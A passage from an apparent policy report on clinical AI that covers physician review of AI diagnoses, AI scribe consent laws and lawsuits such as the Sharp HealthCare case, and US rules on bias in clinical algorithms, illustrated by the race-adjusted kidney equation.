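Penda's arrangement avoids much of the problem seen in the experiments with planted errors, because clinicians have to think about the patient before the AI comments. A false alarm can still mislead them, but they can compare it with the view they have already formed. Many of Penda's clinicians were clinical officers, not physicians, so the arrangement would not satisfy the AMA or the WMA.

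### When AI does better alone

Adding a physician can make the AI's results worse, which is a more awkward finding for the medical associations. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

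Later trials found more benefit from physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* summarizes a follow-up in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, though the physicians took longer to decide. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians saw the AI's opinion first and others gave their own first. Both groups outperformed physicians using conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

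Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston compared an OpenAI reasoning model with physicians using the records of 76 real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for the physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus had led to heart inflammation. The model and the physicians worked only from text, which put the physicians at a disadvantage because they normally see the patient and the scans.

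The largest gap comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company's researchers described in *Science* on October 22, 2026. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the case file and releases only the information requested. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and its grades agreed well with those of physicians.

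MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered tests including a brain MRI, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

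In the 2025 version of the study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, 21 generalist physicians who were barred from looking anything up got 20% of cases right. In the *Science* version, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

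Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with physicians and did not test the two together, but the difficulty of a reviewer's job can be roughly estimated from their scores. On the hardest cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians 36%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only the AI would be right in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). When exactly one of them was right, it would be the AI almost nine times out of ten. A reviewer who always knew which answer to trust would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, while one who always preferred their own answer would lower it to 36%. On the emergency cases, when only one was right, it would be the AI about four times out of five, so a physician would still need good reasons to overrule it.

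### What simulated cases can and cannot show

Researchers using simulated cases know the right answer, can give the same case to every participant, and can plant errors that would be unethical to plant in a real patient's care. The results are good evidence of how well a physician or an AI reasons from the information provided.

Written cases are weaker evidence about practice because somebody has already turned the patient into clear text. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and look sicker or healthier than their records suggest. Nori and colleagues' simulation also generated plausible results for tests missing from the original case. Their 304 cases included no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. In ordinary primary care, where serious disease is rare, such false diagnoses could lead to many unnecessary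 tests.

The comparison with individual generalists also leaves out the specialists they would refer a baffling case to. And simulations can't measure treatment or its results. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Microsoft did not give a start date.

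In April 2026 HealthDay reported a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models gave accurate final diagnoses but were worse at listing the possibilities to consider beforehand. Physicians may therefore have more to add early in a case, when little information is available.

The gap on hard cases remains despite these findings, and a physician facing a puzzling illness would be foolish not to consult such a system. But the experiments undermine the assumption that a physician's final decision is automatically safer.

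### What makes review effective

Physicians need time to review AI output, but time alone doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, more than most clinics allow, and still missed planted errors. Neither the AMA's 2024 principles nor the WMA's Porto statement sets a minimum review time. The closest provision is the WMA's ban on using data that AI collects about clinicians to set unrealistic quotas.

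The case for an independent first reading is stronger. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it, and Penda's results are consistent with this. But a first reading doesn't entirely remove the bias toward the AI's advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms alone and then again with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their reading, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A first reading also takes time, and physicians may worry about how jurors would view a record of their disagreement with AI. The Royal College of Radiologists came closest to requiring a first reading, but its draft guidance covered only trainees.

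Displaying the AI's uncertainty has the least evidence to support it. Directing physicians' attention to the cases where the software's confidence is lowest seems sensible, but it may not change much, judging by the chest x-ray readers who ignored a general warning. A confidence score also can't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The radiology societies' 2019 statement suggested an alert for low certainty, but neither it nor the 2024 statement requires a tool to show the physician its level of certainty for each patient.

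Hospitals could also directly measure how often radiologists catch AI errors by adding a few test cases with known errors to their worklists, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

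## Telling patients about AI and asking their consent

Physicians miss some of AI's errors, so patients have a practical reason to want to know when it is used in their care. The AMA wants physicians to tell them, but does not want to require informed consent. Under American law, whether a physician has to ask permission depends mostly on the state and on whether the tool records the patient's voice. In California, for example, a physician needs a patient's agreement to record a visit with an AI scribe, but can send the patient an AI-written message about a test result without mentioning AI if a licensed person has read it first.

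### What happens to a recorded visit

AI scribes differ in their details, but most work roughly like this:

1. The physician starts an app, often on a smartphone placed between physician and patient. It records everything anyone says in the room, including relatives.
2. The app sends the audio to the vendor's servers, where software transcribes it, tells the speakers apart and leaves out irrelevant talk.
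3. The software drafts a clinical note, which the physician corrects and signs.
4. The vendor keeps the audio for a time and then deletes it.

How long vendors keep patient data varies. One San Diego health system told a patient that its vendor keeps recordings for about 30 days. A New York physician quoted in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) had heard that the data would stay "at some place" for up to a year while the product team studied the transcripts.

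The vendor's staff may also have access to the recording. According to *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025), early AI scribes sent each recording to an outside company, where a person reviewed it, but newer versions skip this step. The federal privacy law HIPAA probably covers the vendor as a contractor of the hospital. But it stops applying to a recording once someone has removed the details that identify the patient, which is harder to do with a voice than with a name.

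Patients may have no right to hear the recording. In 2026 Gail Raphael sought the audio of a telehealth visit with The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. The physician had withdrawn from her care at the end of the visit. Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a county judge ruled against her on August 7. The judge found that the clinic used the recording for an "administrative purpose", which the state's medical records law exempts. The AMA had supported the clinic, comparing the audio to dictation or handwritten notes.

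That comparison overlooks that a scribe's recording includes the patient's words, while dictation contains only the physician's. The recording is the best evidence of what the two said to each other, and once the vendor deletes it, neither can use it to settle a dispute about the note. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

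Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, began using Abridge's AI scribe in April 2025. Jose Saucedo visited a Sharp clinic that July and later read in his notes that staff had told him about the recording and that he had "consented". He says neither is true. On November 26 he filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court. By the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Saucedo is seeking damages, corrected medical records and an order to stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent.

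The allegation about the notes is more serious than the claim that a clinician forgot to ask. Saucedo's lawyers say that Sharp knew it had no reliable process for obtaining consent but used "boilerplate language" in the record anyway, according to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*. They also claim that Abridge's software inserted this language automatically. If they are right, Sharp cannot use its charts to show which patients agreed. When Saucedo asked for the recording to be deleted, Sharp allegedly replied that the vendor would keep it for 30 days and offered to remove or change the note instead. Sharp has declined to comment.

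The suit relies on three California statutes, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a vendor's analysis:

- Penal Code section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents.
- Penal Code section 631 prohibits intercepting a communication without consent.
- The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act requires a patient's written authorization before a provider discloses identifiable medical information to third parties.

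Section 632 looks like the simplest claim, because Saucedo can win on it whatever Abridge did with the audio. Section 631 is harder, since a vendor that only helps one side record may not count as a third party listening in. A 2025 federal ruling helps him here. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the court let a customer sue the AI company that handled her phone order to Domino's Pizza, and judged whether the company was a third party by what it was capable of doing with the recordings. On the medical confidentiality claim, Sharp can probably argue that a company processing records on its behalf falls under an exception.

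California's penal code allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so 100,000 unlawful recordings could cost Sharp $500 million. That risk would push Sharp to settle if the court lets Saucedo represent all those patients. The court may hesitate because some clinicians presumably did ask for consent, and it might have to establish patient by patient who gave it.

The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and it appears not to have been settled or decided on its merits since. Patients have also sued other users of Abridge. The *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, filed in federal court in April, makes similar allegations about consent. In November a class action accused health care providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, according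 to *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026).

Other hospitals in San Diego show that asking is feasible. UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit, according to Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*. Kaiser Permanente also expects staff to ask patients and anyone accompanying them.

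Patients in many other states could not bring Saucedo's main claim, because those states' recording laws require only one person in the conversation to consent, and the physician can be that person. In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first state with a law specifically about AI scribes. Providers there must tell patients about the scribe, let them opt out, and check the note for accuracy, according to JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws*. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) points out that they do not have to tell patients about other uses of AI, such as reading x-rays.

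### AI-drafted messages and California's AB 3030

Many patients now send their physicians questions through an online portal, and AI can draft the replies. Recording laws do not apply to these messages because no audio is recorded. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a separate statute that Governor Newsom signed that September, covers them in California.

The law applies when a hospital, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken communication about a patient's health. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters fall outside it. A communication that the law covers must explain how to reach a human and carry a disclaimer that AI generated it. The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

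- at the beginning of a letter or email
- on display throughout an online chat or a video
- spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication. Suppose a patient writes that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy and asks whether she can stop taking them. The reply needs a disclaimer if software answers her directly, but not if a nurse reads and approves the draft before sending it, even without changing anything. In its 2024 principles, the AMA goes further on paper by asking hospitals to label AI-written material meant for patients.

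The exemption sensibly rewards practices for having someone check messages, which protects patients more than a notice in small print does. But the statute does not define how careful the review must be, and a clinician with 60 drafts to clear in a morning may approve most of them at a glance. In experiments, physicians accepted many wrong suggestions even when they had plenty of time. The patient with the blood pressure tablets could not tell whether the nurse had thought about her question.

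The Medical Board of California and the Osteopathic Medical Board have jurisdiction over physicians who violate the act, and the state's Department of Public Health has jurisdiction over licensed hospitals and clinics. The act sets no fine and relies on these bodies' existing powers. Both boards expected to add a complaint process to their websites, according to Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024). Complaints are an unreliable way to detect violations because patients will usually assume that a person wrote an unlabeled message. It is unclear whether either board has disciplined anyone under the act.

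### Disclosure in Texas

Texas has two overlapping laws on telling patients about AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* is mainly about electronic health records. HB 149, a broader AI law known as TRAIGA, has a section on health care. Holland & Knight (2025) and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* describe that section, and Learnsignal's *Texas's New AI Healthcare Laws* covers its enforcement.

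| | SB 1188 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | September 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Uses covered | AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment | AI in diagnosis or treatment, and possibly almost any AI connected with care |
| When to tell the patient | Not specified | Before or when care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general, and licensing agencies after three violations | The attorney general only |
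| Penalties | Up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 for knowingly using health information for financial gain; possible loss of license | Civil penalties, usually after notice and a chance to fix the problem |

SB 1188 requires practitioners both to review records that AI creates and to disclose their diagnostic use of AI. This is stricter than AB 3030, because reviewing the output does not excuse them from telling the patient. SB 1188 probably doesn't cover an AI scribe that only writes down the visit, though HB 149 may.

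The fines in SB 1188 for negligent and knowing violations are hard to predict. Both apply to a violation in a single year "regardless of how long the violation continues during that year". If a physician negligently fails to tell 1,000 patients about a diagnostic tool, that could count as one continuing violation, with a maximum fine of $5,000, or as 1,000 violations, with a maximum of $5 million.

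Neither law requires physicians to ask patients for permission to use AI. Holland & Knight explain that HB 149 should let patients make informed decisions, such as whether to see a different provider. Patients in an emergency room or a town with one clinic have little opportunity to switch. A notice among the forms for new patients might satisfy the law if it is clear and conspicuous.

It is unclear whether Texas has penalized a provider under either law, and patients cannot sue under HB 149. So far, the most visible pressure on hospitals has come from patients' lawyers using privacy laws much older than AI scribes.

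### What patients want to know

Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health who had experience with AI scribes. About 75% were comfortable with their physician using one. After a brief description of the technology, 81.6% agreed to its use, but only 55.3% agreed after a longer description that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

The longer description added several facts at once, so the survey cannot show which of them put patients off. The vendor's role is a likely reason, because 59.2% of the patients did not want the vendor to have their data. The sample was also young and well educated. The average age was 37, and more than four in five patients had finished college.

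The result still raises doubts about the scripts that clinicians use. Abridge suggests that they mention "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask if that is okay. This discloses the recording but not that a company will receive the audio. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study based on observation and interviews, reports that many physicians struggled to answer questions about where the data go and what would happen in a breach.

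Recording can also change what patients say. In the NYU survey, 35% expected to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 51% when discussing illegal activity. The mental health figure is a concern because, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), mental health providers are increasingly using AI to record their sessions.

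In the same survey, 63% of patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 43% were comfortable with it supporting treatment plans and 30% with it supporting diagnosis. Of these three uses, Rhode Island requires notice only for note-writing, the one that worried patients least.

*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026), a smaller British survey of 55 people in a fracture clinic waiting room, found less agreement about being told. Half wanted staff to tell them about a scribe, and the rest were split evenly between not minding and preferring not to know. Yet about two-thirds wanted staff to ask for consent at every visit or every use. At least eight people therefore wanted repeated consent but had not said they wanted to be told, which suggests that some found the questions confusing. A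 firmer finding is that 22% would rather their clinician did not use a scribe at all.

AMA delegates who objected to disclosure in 2024 feared it would damage patients' trust in physicians. Neither survey measured trust before and after a disclosure, so neither can show whether it does. But in the British survey, 56% of respondents trusted their doctor to use a scribe properly, while 48% trusted the health system to protect their data. If patients' doubts are mainly about what happens to their data, physicians would probably lose little trust by being open about their own use of AI.

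### When physicians should ask permission

Asking for consent is easiest to justify when the visit is recorded. A physician's note leaves out most of what a patient says, but a recording keeps all of it, including remarks about a spouse, an employer or a crime. Asking also takes only a few seconds. James Bigham, a family physician in Wisconsin, told Medscape Medical News that he places the recording device in view and pauses it if a patient wants part of the conversation left out.

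Reusing the data to improve a vendor's products calls for separate permission, because it does not help the patient being treated. In November 2026 a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products without proper consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, according to Van Alstin in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

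A patient's agreement to a recording does not cover every later use of it. Gerke and Simon describe an older criminal case in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

There is also a good case for asking patients' consent before using experimental tools. A patient diagnosed with a tool that nobody has tested on similar patients takes on a risk of unknown size, partly so that others can find out how well the tool works. This is close to taking part in research, for which physicians have long had to ask consent.

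The main argument against requiring consent is that physicians do not ask patients before using other software, such as drug interaction alerts. Gerke and Simon conclude that informed consent law probably does not require physicians to disclose their use of an AI scribe, because it is not a treatment and plays no part in the physician's decision. With a few exceptions, they think the same is true of AI that helps form a treatment recommendation, though they consider physicians' ethical duties broader than their legal ones.

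The argument works well for a tested tool that sorts a radiologist's worklist, and for a drafted message that a nurse has actually checked. A general notice that the practice uses such tools should be enough in these cases, much like the WMA's "consent for governance". The argument works badly for scribes, because they record the patient and a drug interaction alert does not. The AMA's position in the Raphael case weakens it further, because if the audio is only an administrative aid and not part of the patient's care, it is hard to claim that patients accept the recording simply by coming in for care.

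Opponents also warn that consent will become a formality. Gerke and Simon discuss a fictional patient who plans to ask about using cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and so declines an AI scribe on the form. At the visit, the medical assistant remarks that "most patients consent". The physician mentions relying on the tool and asks whether the patient has a specific concern. The patient gives in, lets the visit be recorded, and never asks about the drugs.

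A practice can reduce this problem by asking about fewer tools and asking properly. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent to recording should be separate from the other paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it. Patients also need to be able to refuse without penalty. The WMA would let patients refuse AI only "where feasible", but refusing an AI scribe is nearly always feasible because the physician can type the note. Refusing will be much harder at hospitals that shorten appointments on the assumption that every physician uses a scribe.

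## Bias and the US rule on clinical algorithms

The associations and colleges agree that AI should not serve some groups of patients worse than others, but most of them cannot enforce this. In the United States the principle is also law. A 2024 federal rule prohibits hospitals, practices and insurers that take federal money from discriminating through the tools they use in clinical decisions, and requires them to look for the risk. The best-documented example of such discrimination comes from a simple formula for kidney function, which does not use AI.

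### How the kidney equation delayed transplants

Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Measuring kidney function directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it with an equation that uses the patient's blood creatinine level, age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function.

A widely used equation from 2009 also adjusted for race, multiplying the kidney function estimate for Black patients by 1.159. In the studies behind it, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle. Patients have since called this assumption false in lawsuits, according to *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024).

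The adjustment did most harm near an eGFR of 20, the level at which a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant. Two men of the same age with the same creatinine, one white and one Black, might both have an estimate of 18 before any adjustment. The white man can start building up waiting time immediately, but the Black man's estimate is adjusted to about 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so he can't start until his unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). If his kidneys lose two points a year, he starts about 16 months later than a white man with the same decline, who qualifies at 20.

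Having a physician in the loop did not protect patients, because each result came from a standard formula and looked plausible on its own. Some laboratory reports showed the adjustment openly, giving one value for Black patients and another for everyone else.

### Replacing the equation and correcting waiting times

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in the equation that estimates kidney function. The task force recommended a race-neutral equation, according to the review article *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. The replacement, published in 2021, uses only creatinine, age and sex, so patients who match on all three now get the same result regardless of race. But it tends to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in other patients.

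The two societies could only recommend the change, but the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network could require it because hospitals must belong to the network to receive donated organs. Its board voted on June 27, 2022 to bar race-based equations, and the ban took effect a month later, according to a network briefing paper (OPTN).

The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. From January 5, 2023, the network therefore gave every kidney program a year to search its waiting list for these patients and apply to have their waiting times backdated (Poff, 2025). Candidates qualified if the list recorded them as Black and old laboratory results put their eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment but at 20 or below without it (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023). Good Morning America reported that one woman's start date moved from April 2019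 to 2015.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay (2026). That gain is large relative to the average wait for a kidney, which is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The study HealthDay reported on, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, compared transplant rates before and after the correction began. The rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly, in parallel with the rate for everyone else.

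Researchers did not assign the policy at random, so something else could have caused the rise. But a general increase in donated kidneys should have helped other candidates too, and their rate did not change significantly.

A commentator quoted by ConsultantLive goes a little too far in taking this to mean that the correction did not disadvantage other patients. Black candidates made up 31% of those studied, so if the supply of kidneys were fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others (5.3 × 31 ÷ 69). A loss that small could be hard to detect. Any such loss would have fallen on patients who had been ahead in the queue partly because of a faulty formula.

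The correction missed many people it was meant for. At one transplant center, only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients got waiting time back, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Of the rest, 104 lacked the old laboratory records, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. The correction also did not help patients who never reached the list because their doctors had relied on an inflated eGFR and not referred them.

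### What the 2024 rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to clinical algorithms in a rule published on May 6, 2024. The relevant provision is 45 CFR 92.210, which appears in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). It has three parts:

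- Covered organizations must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". This has applied since July 5, 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty and the duty to identify tools have applied since May 1, 2025.

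The rule's definition of a tool includes anything, automated or not, that supports a clinical decision, so it covers both paper flowcharts and neural networks. The rule does not cover billing, scheduling or medical coding software that is unrelated to clinical decisions, according to The National Law Review.

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that the rule applies to any provider that takes Medicare payments, a group that includes nearly every hospital and most physicians. The rule also applies to insurers that receive federal money, but not to developers that only sell software.

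HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the rule and explained "reasonable efforts" in a letter of January 10, 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. To identify risky tools, a hospital could read published research, ask vendors what inputs their products use, and keep a register of its AI. In judging whether a hospital did enough, OCR would consider the hospital's size and resources, what was publicly known about the tool, what the developer had disclosed, whether the hospital had altered the tool, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. OCR would expect more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small practice.

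For the kidney equation, the obvious way to reduce the risk is to switch to the race-neutral version. A hospital that keeps the old one must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked "Black" don't lose referrals or places on a transplant list because of it. For other tools, OCR suggested training staff, conducting audits, letting staff override the output, and telling patients that the hospital uses a tool it has identified as risky. OCR expected to look more closely at the use of race than at the use of age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose. It has not said how often anyone must reassess a tool, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

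The rule's main weakness is that the duty to look for bias covers only tools whose inputs measure a protected trait. Suppose a hospital chooses patients for extra nursing support using software that predicts need from past medical spending. If Black patients have had less access to care, they have spent less than equally sick white patients, and the software will rank them as healthier without using their race. The general ban on discrimination might cover this, but the duty to look for bias probably doesn't.

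OCR's letter made that limit less clear by including the pulse oximeter among its examples. This fingertip device can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, but it doesn't take race as an input, so OCR seems to have read the duty more broadly than the text supports. The letter came ten days before a change of administration, and the current leadership may not share that reading.

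The rule sets no fines. If OCR finds discrimination, it can order the organization to remedy the effects, including for former patients. If the organization does not cooperate, OCR can start proceedings to suspend or end its federal funding. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare, so OCR would probably use this penalty only in an extreme case.

### Why a physician usually cannot test for bias alone

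OCR suggested checking whether a tool's output varies with race or another protected trait. A physician could enter the same patient twice, changing only the race. This would quickly reveal that the kidney equation's result depends on race. It would not detect bias in x-ray software that doesn't use race as an input, even if that software missed more disease in Black patients.

Finding that kind of bias requires comparing the tool's results with what was actually wrong with the patients, separately for each group. There are three common measures:

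- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags.
- Calibration is whether the predicted risks come true, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

A tool can perform equally well for two groups on one measure and poorly for one of them on another. If a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally cannot have equal sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value in both, so somebody has to decide which errors are worse. For a cancer that is curable if found early, unequal sensitivity is usually the bigger concern.

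A small practice usually has too few patients to validate a tool, and comparing groups takes even more. Suppose a practice has 2,000 patients, 200 of them Black, and each year 2% of patients develop a disease that a tool should detect. The tool catches 90% of cases in white patients and 70% in Black patients, a serious difference. But the practice will see only about four cases a year among its Black patients, and the tool has a 24% chance of catching all four (0.7⁴). To have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, the practice would need about 62 cases in each group. Collecting them among its Black patients would take more than 15 years, and the developer would have replaced the tool long before then.

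Data from more patients would not solve every problem, because the records may be biased too. If physicians have also missed the disease more often in Black patients, the charts list those patients as healthy, and a tool that misses them appears to be right. The records may also list patients' race incorrectly. Poff reports that the transplant network's minority affairs committee proposed requiring programs to have a written procedure for confirming patients' race.

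Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the developer. To judge a tool, a physician would need:

- every input, including ones that can stand in for race, such as address, type of insurance or past spending
- the outcome the model learned to predict, and how the developer measured it
- the number of patients in each group in the test data, and how many of them had the disease
- sensitivity, false alarms and calibration for each group, with margins of error
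- the same results again after each significant update.

The AMA's 2024 disclosure list covers part of this, but developers don't have to follow it. A separate federal rule was due to require vendors of electronic health records, from 2025, to tell users when a built-in predictive tool relies on demographic data. The AMA pointed out that the rule does not cover tools that physicians open in a web browser or on a phone.

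### The AMA's objection and the replies

The AMA supports the ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms. But when HHS proposed the rule in 2022, the association "strongly opposed" creating new liability for physicians who use AI. Since 2019, its policy has said that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, usually the developer. It also notes that physicians often don't know that a vendor has built AI into their record system. The AMA would prefer that the law require transparency, where feasible, about how tools are designed and deployed, including possible sources of inequity.

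The American Hospital Association (AHA) asked HHS to ensure that beneficial algorithms would "not be over-deterred" and to support the appropriate use of race and other characteristics in clinical decisions. A hospital afraid of an investigation might drop a useful tool only because it uses the patient's sex or age.

HHS replied in a fact sheet that the provision is "not intended to hinder the use of such tools" (Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*). Its defenders can also point out that it requires only reasonable efforts. OCR wrote in its letter that what counts as reasonable depends on an organization's resources and the information available to it.

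The AMA is right that physicians can't find most bias themselves, and it would have a very strong case if the rule held them responsible for every biased result, but the rule requires much less. A three-physician practice could probably meet the duty to look for bias by listing its tools, asking each vendor about inputs, checking whether researchers or specialty societies had raised concerns, and recording the replies. The AMA's objection is weakest for the kidney equation. Any physician could see that it used race, and exempting users from responsibility would have removed one reason to stop using it.

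The AMA's better point is that the rule leaves out vendors. A practice must make reasonable efforts to learn what is in a tool, but Section 1557 doesn't require the vendor to answer. A small practice has little leverage, so it will likely end up with only a record of unanswered requests, which might satisfy OCR without making any patient safer. Requiring developers to publish results for each group would do more to protect patients, and it would fit the AMA's own principles.

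### The rule's status in late 2026

The provision on clinical algorithms, section 92.210, remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule still applies.

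A change in July 2026 probably weakened the rule more. HHS announced that it would no longer enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal ban on race discrimination by recipients of federal money, against practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. It will still act against intentional discrimination and will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of aging services providers.

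The change to the Title VI regulations probably also removed the effects test from the Section 1557 regulations, which take their specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations. LeadingAge, however, describes the change as limited to Title VI. A patient could still argue that Section 1557's general ban on discrimination covers unequal effects. HHS left in place the duties to identify and reduce risk, which don't depend on proving intent.

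If OCR now pursues only intentional race discrimination, the ban will work best against the crudest tools, such as the kidney equation, which was explicitly designed to treat patients differently because of their race. The software that ranks patients by past spending was not designed that way, and a hospital that bought it in good faith did not intend to discriminate. Most bias in modern AI is likely to be similarly indirect and unintended.

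OCR's director, Paula Stannard, defended the change by saying that HHS would not press doctors to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Her concern has some basis, since a hospital could equalize its referral rates by referring patients who don't need a referral. But a hospital can check whether a tool misses more disease in one group without having to equalize any rates. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), which defends the effects test, said a similar Justice Department rule left "a profound enforcement gap".

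HHS mentioned no case against a hospital or physician over a clinical algorithm in its announcement, and it is unclear whether OCR has ever brought one under section 92.210. A growing number of specialties and institutions have nonetheless moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The kidney societies and the transplant network dropped the race adjustment before the rule existed.

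Patients had filed at least ten lawsuits over the kidney equation by October 2024 against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the transplant network, Robinson reports. In one, Anthony Randall, a Black transplant candidate, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. A federal court let the Title VI claim go ahead in March 2024, according to a case summary from Midpage (2024). In February 2026 a judge was considering whether to let the case proceed as a class action for thousands of patients (Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026).

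UNOS has asked to be dismissed from a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. If courts accept that argument, patients will have to pursue the hospitals that chose the equation, and many of those hospitals will reply that they followed standard practice at the time.

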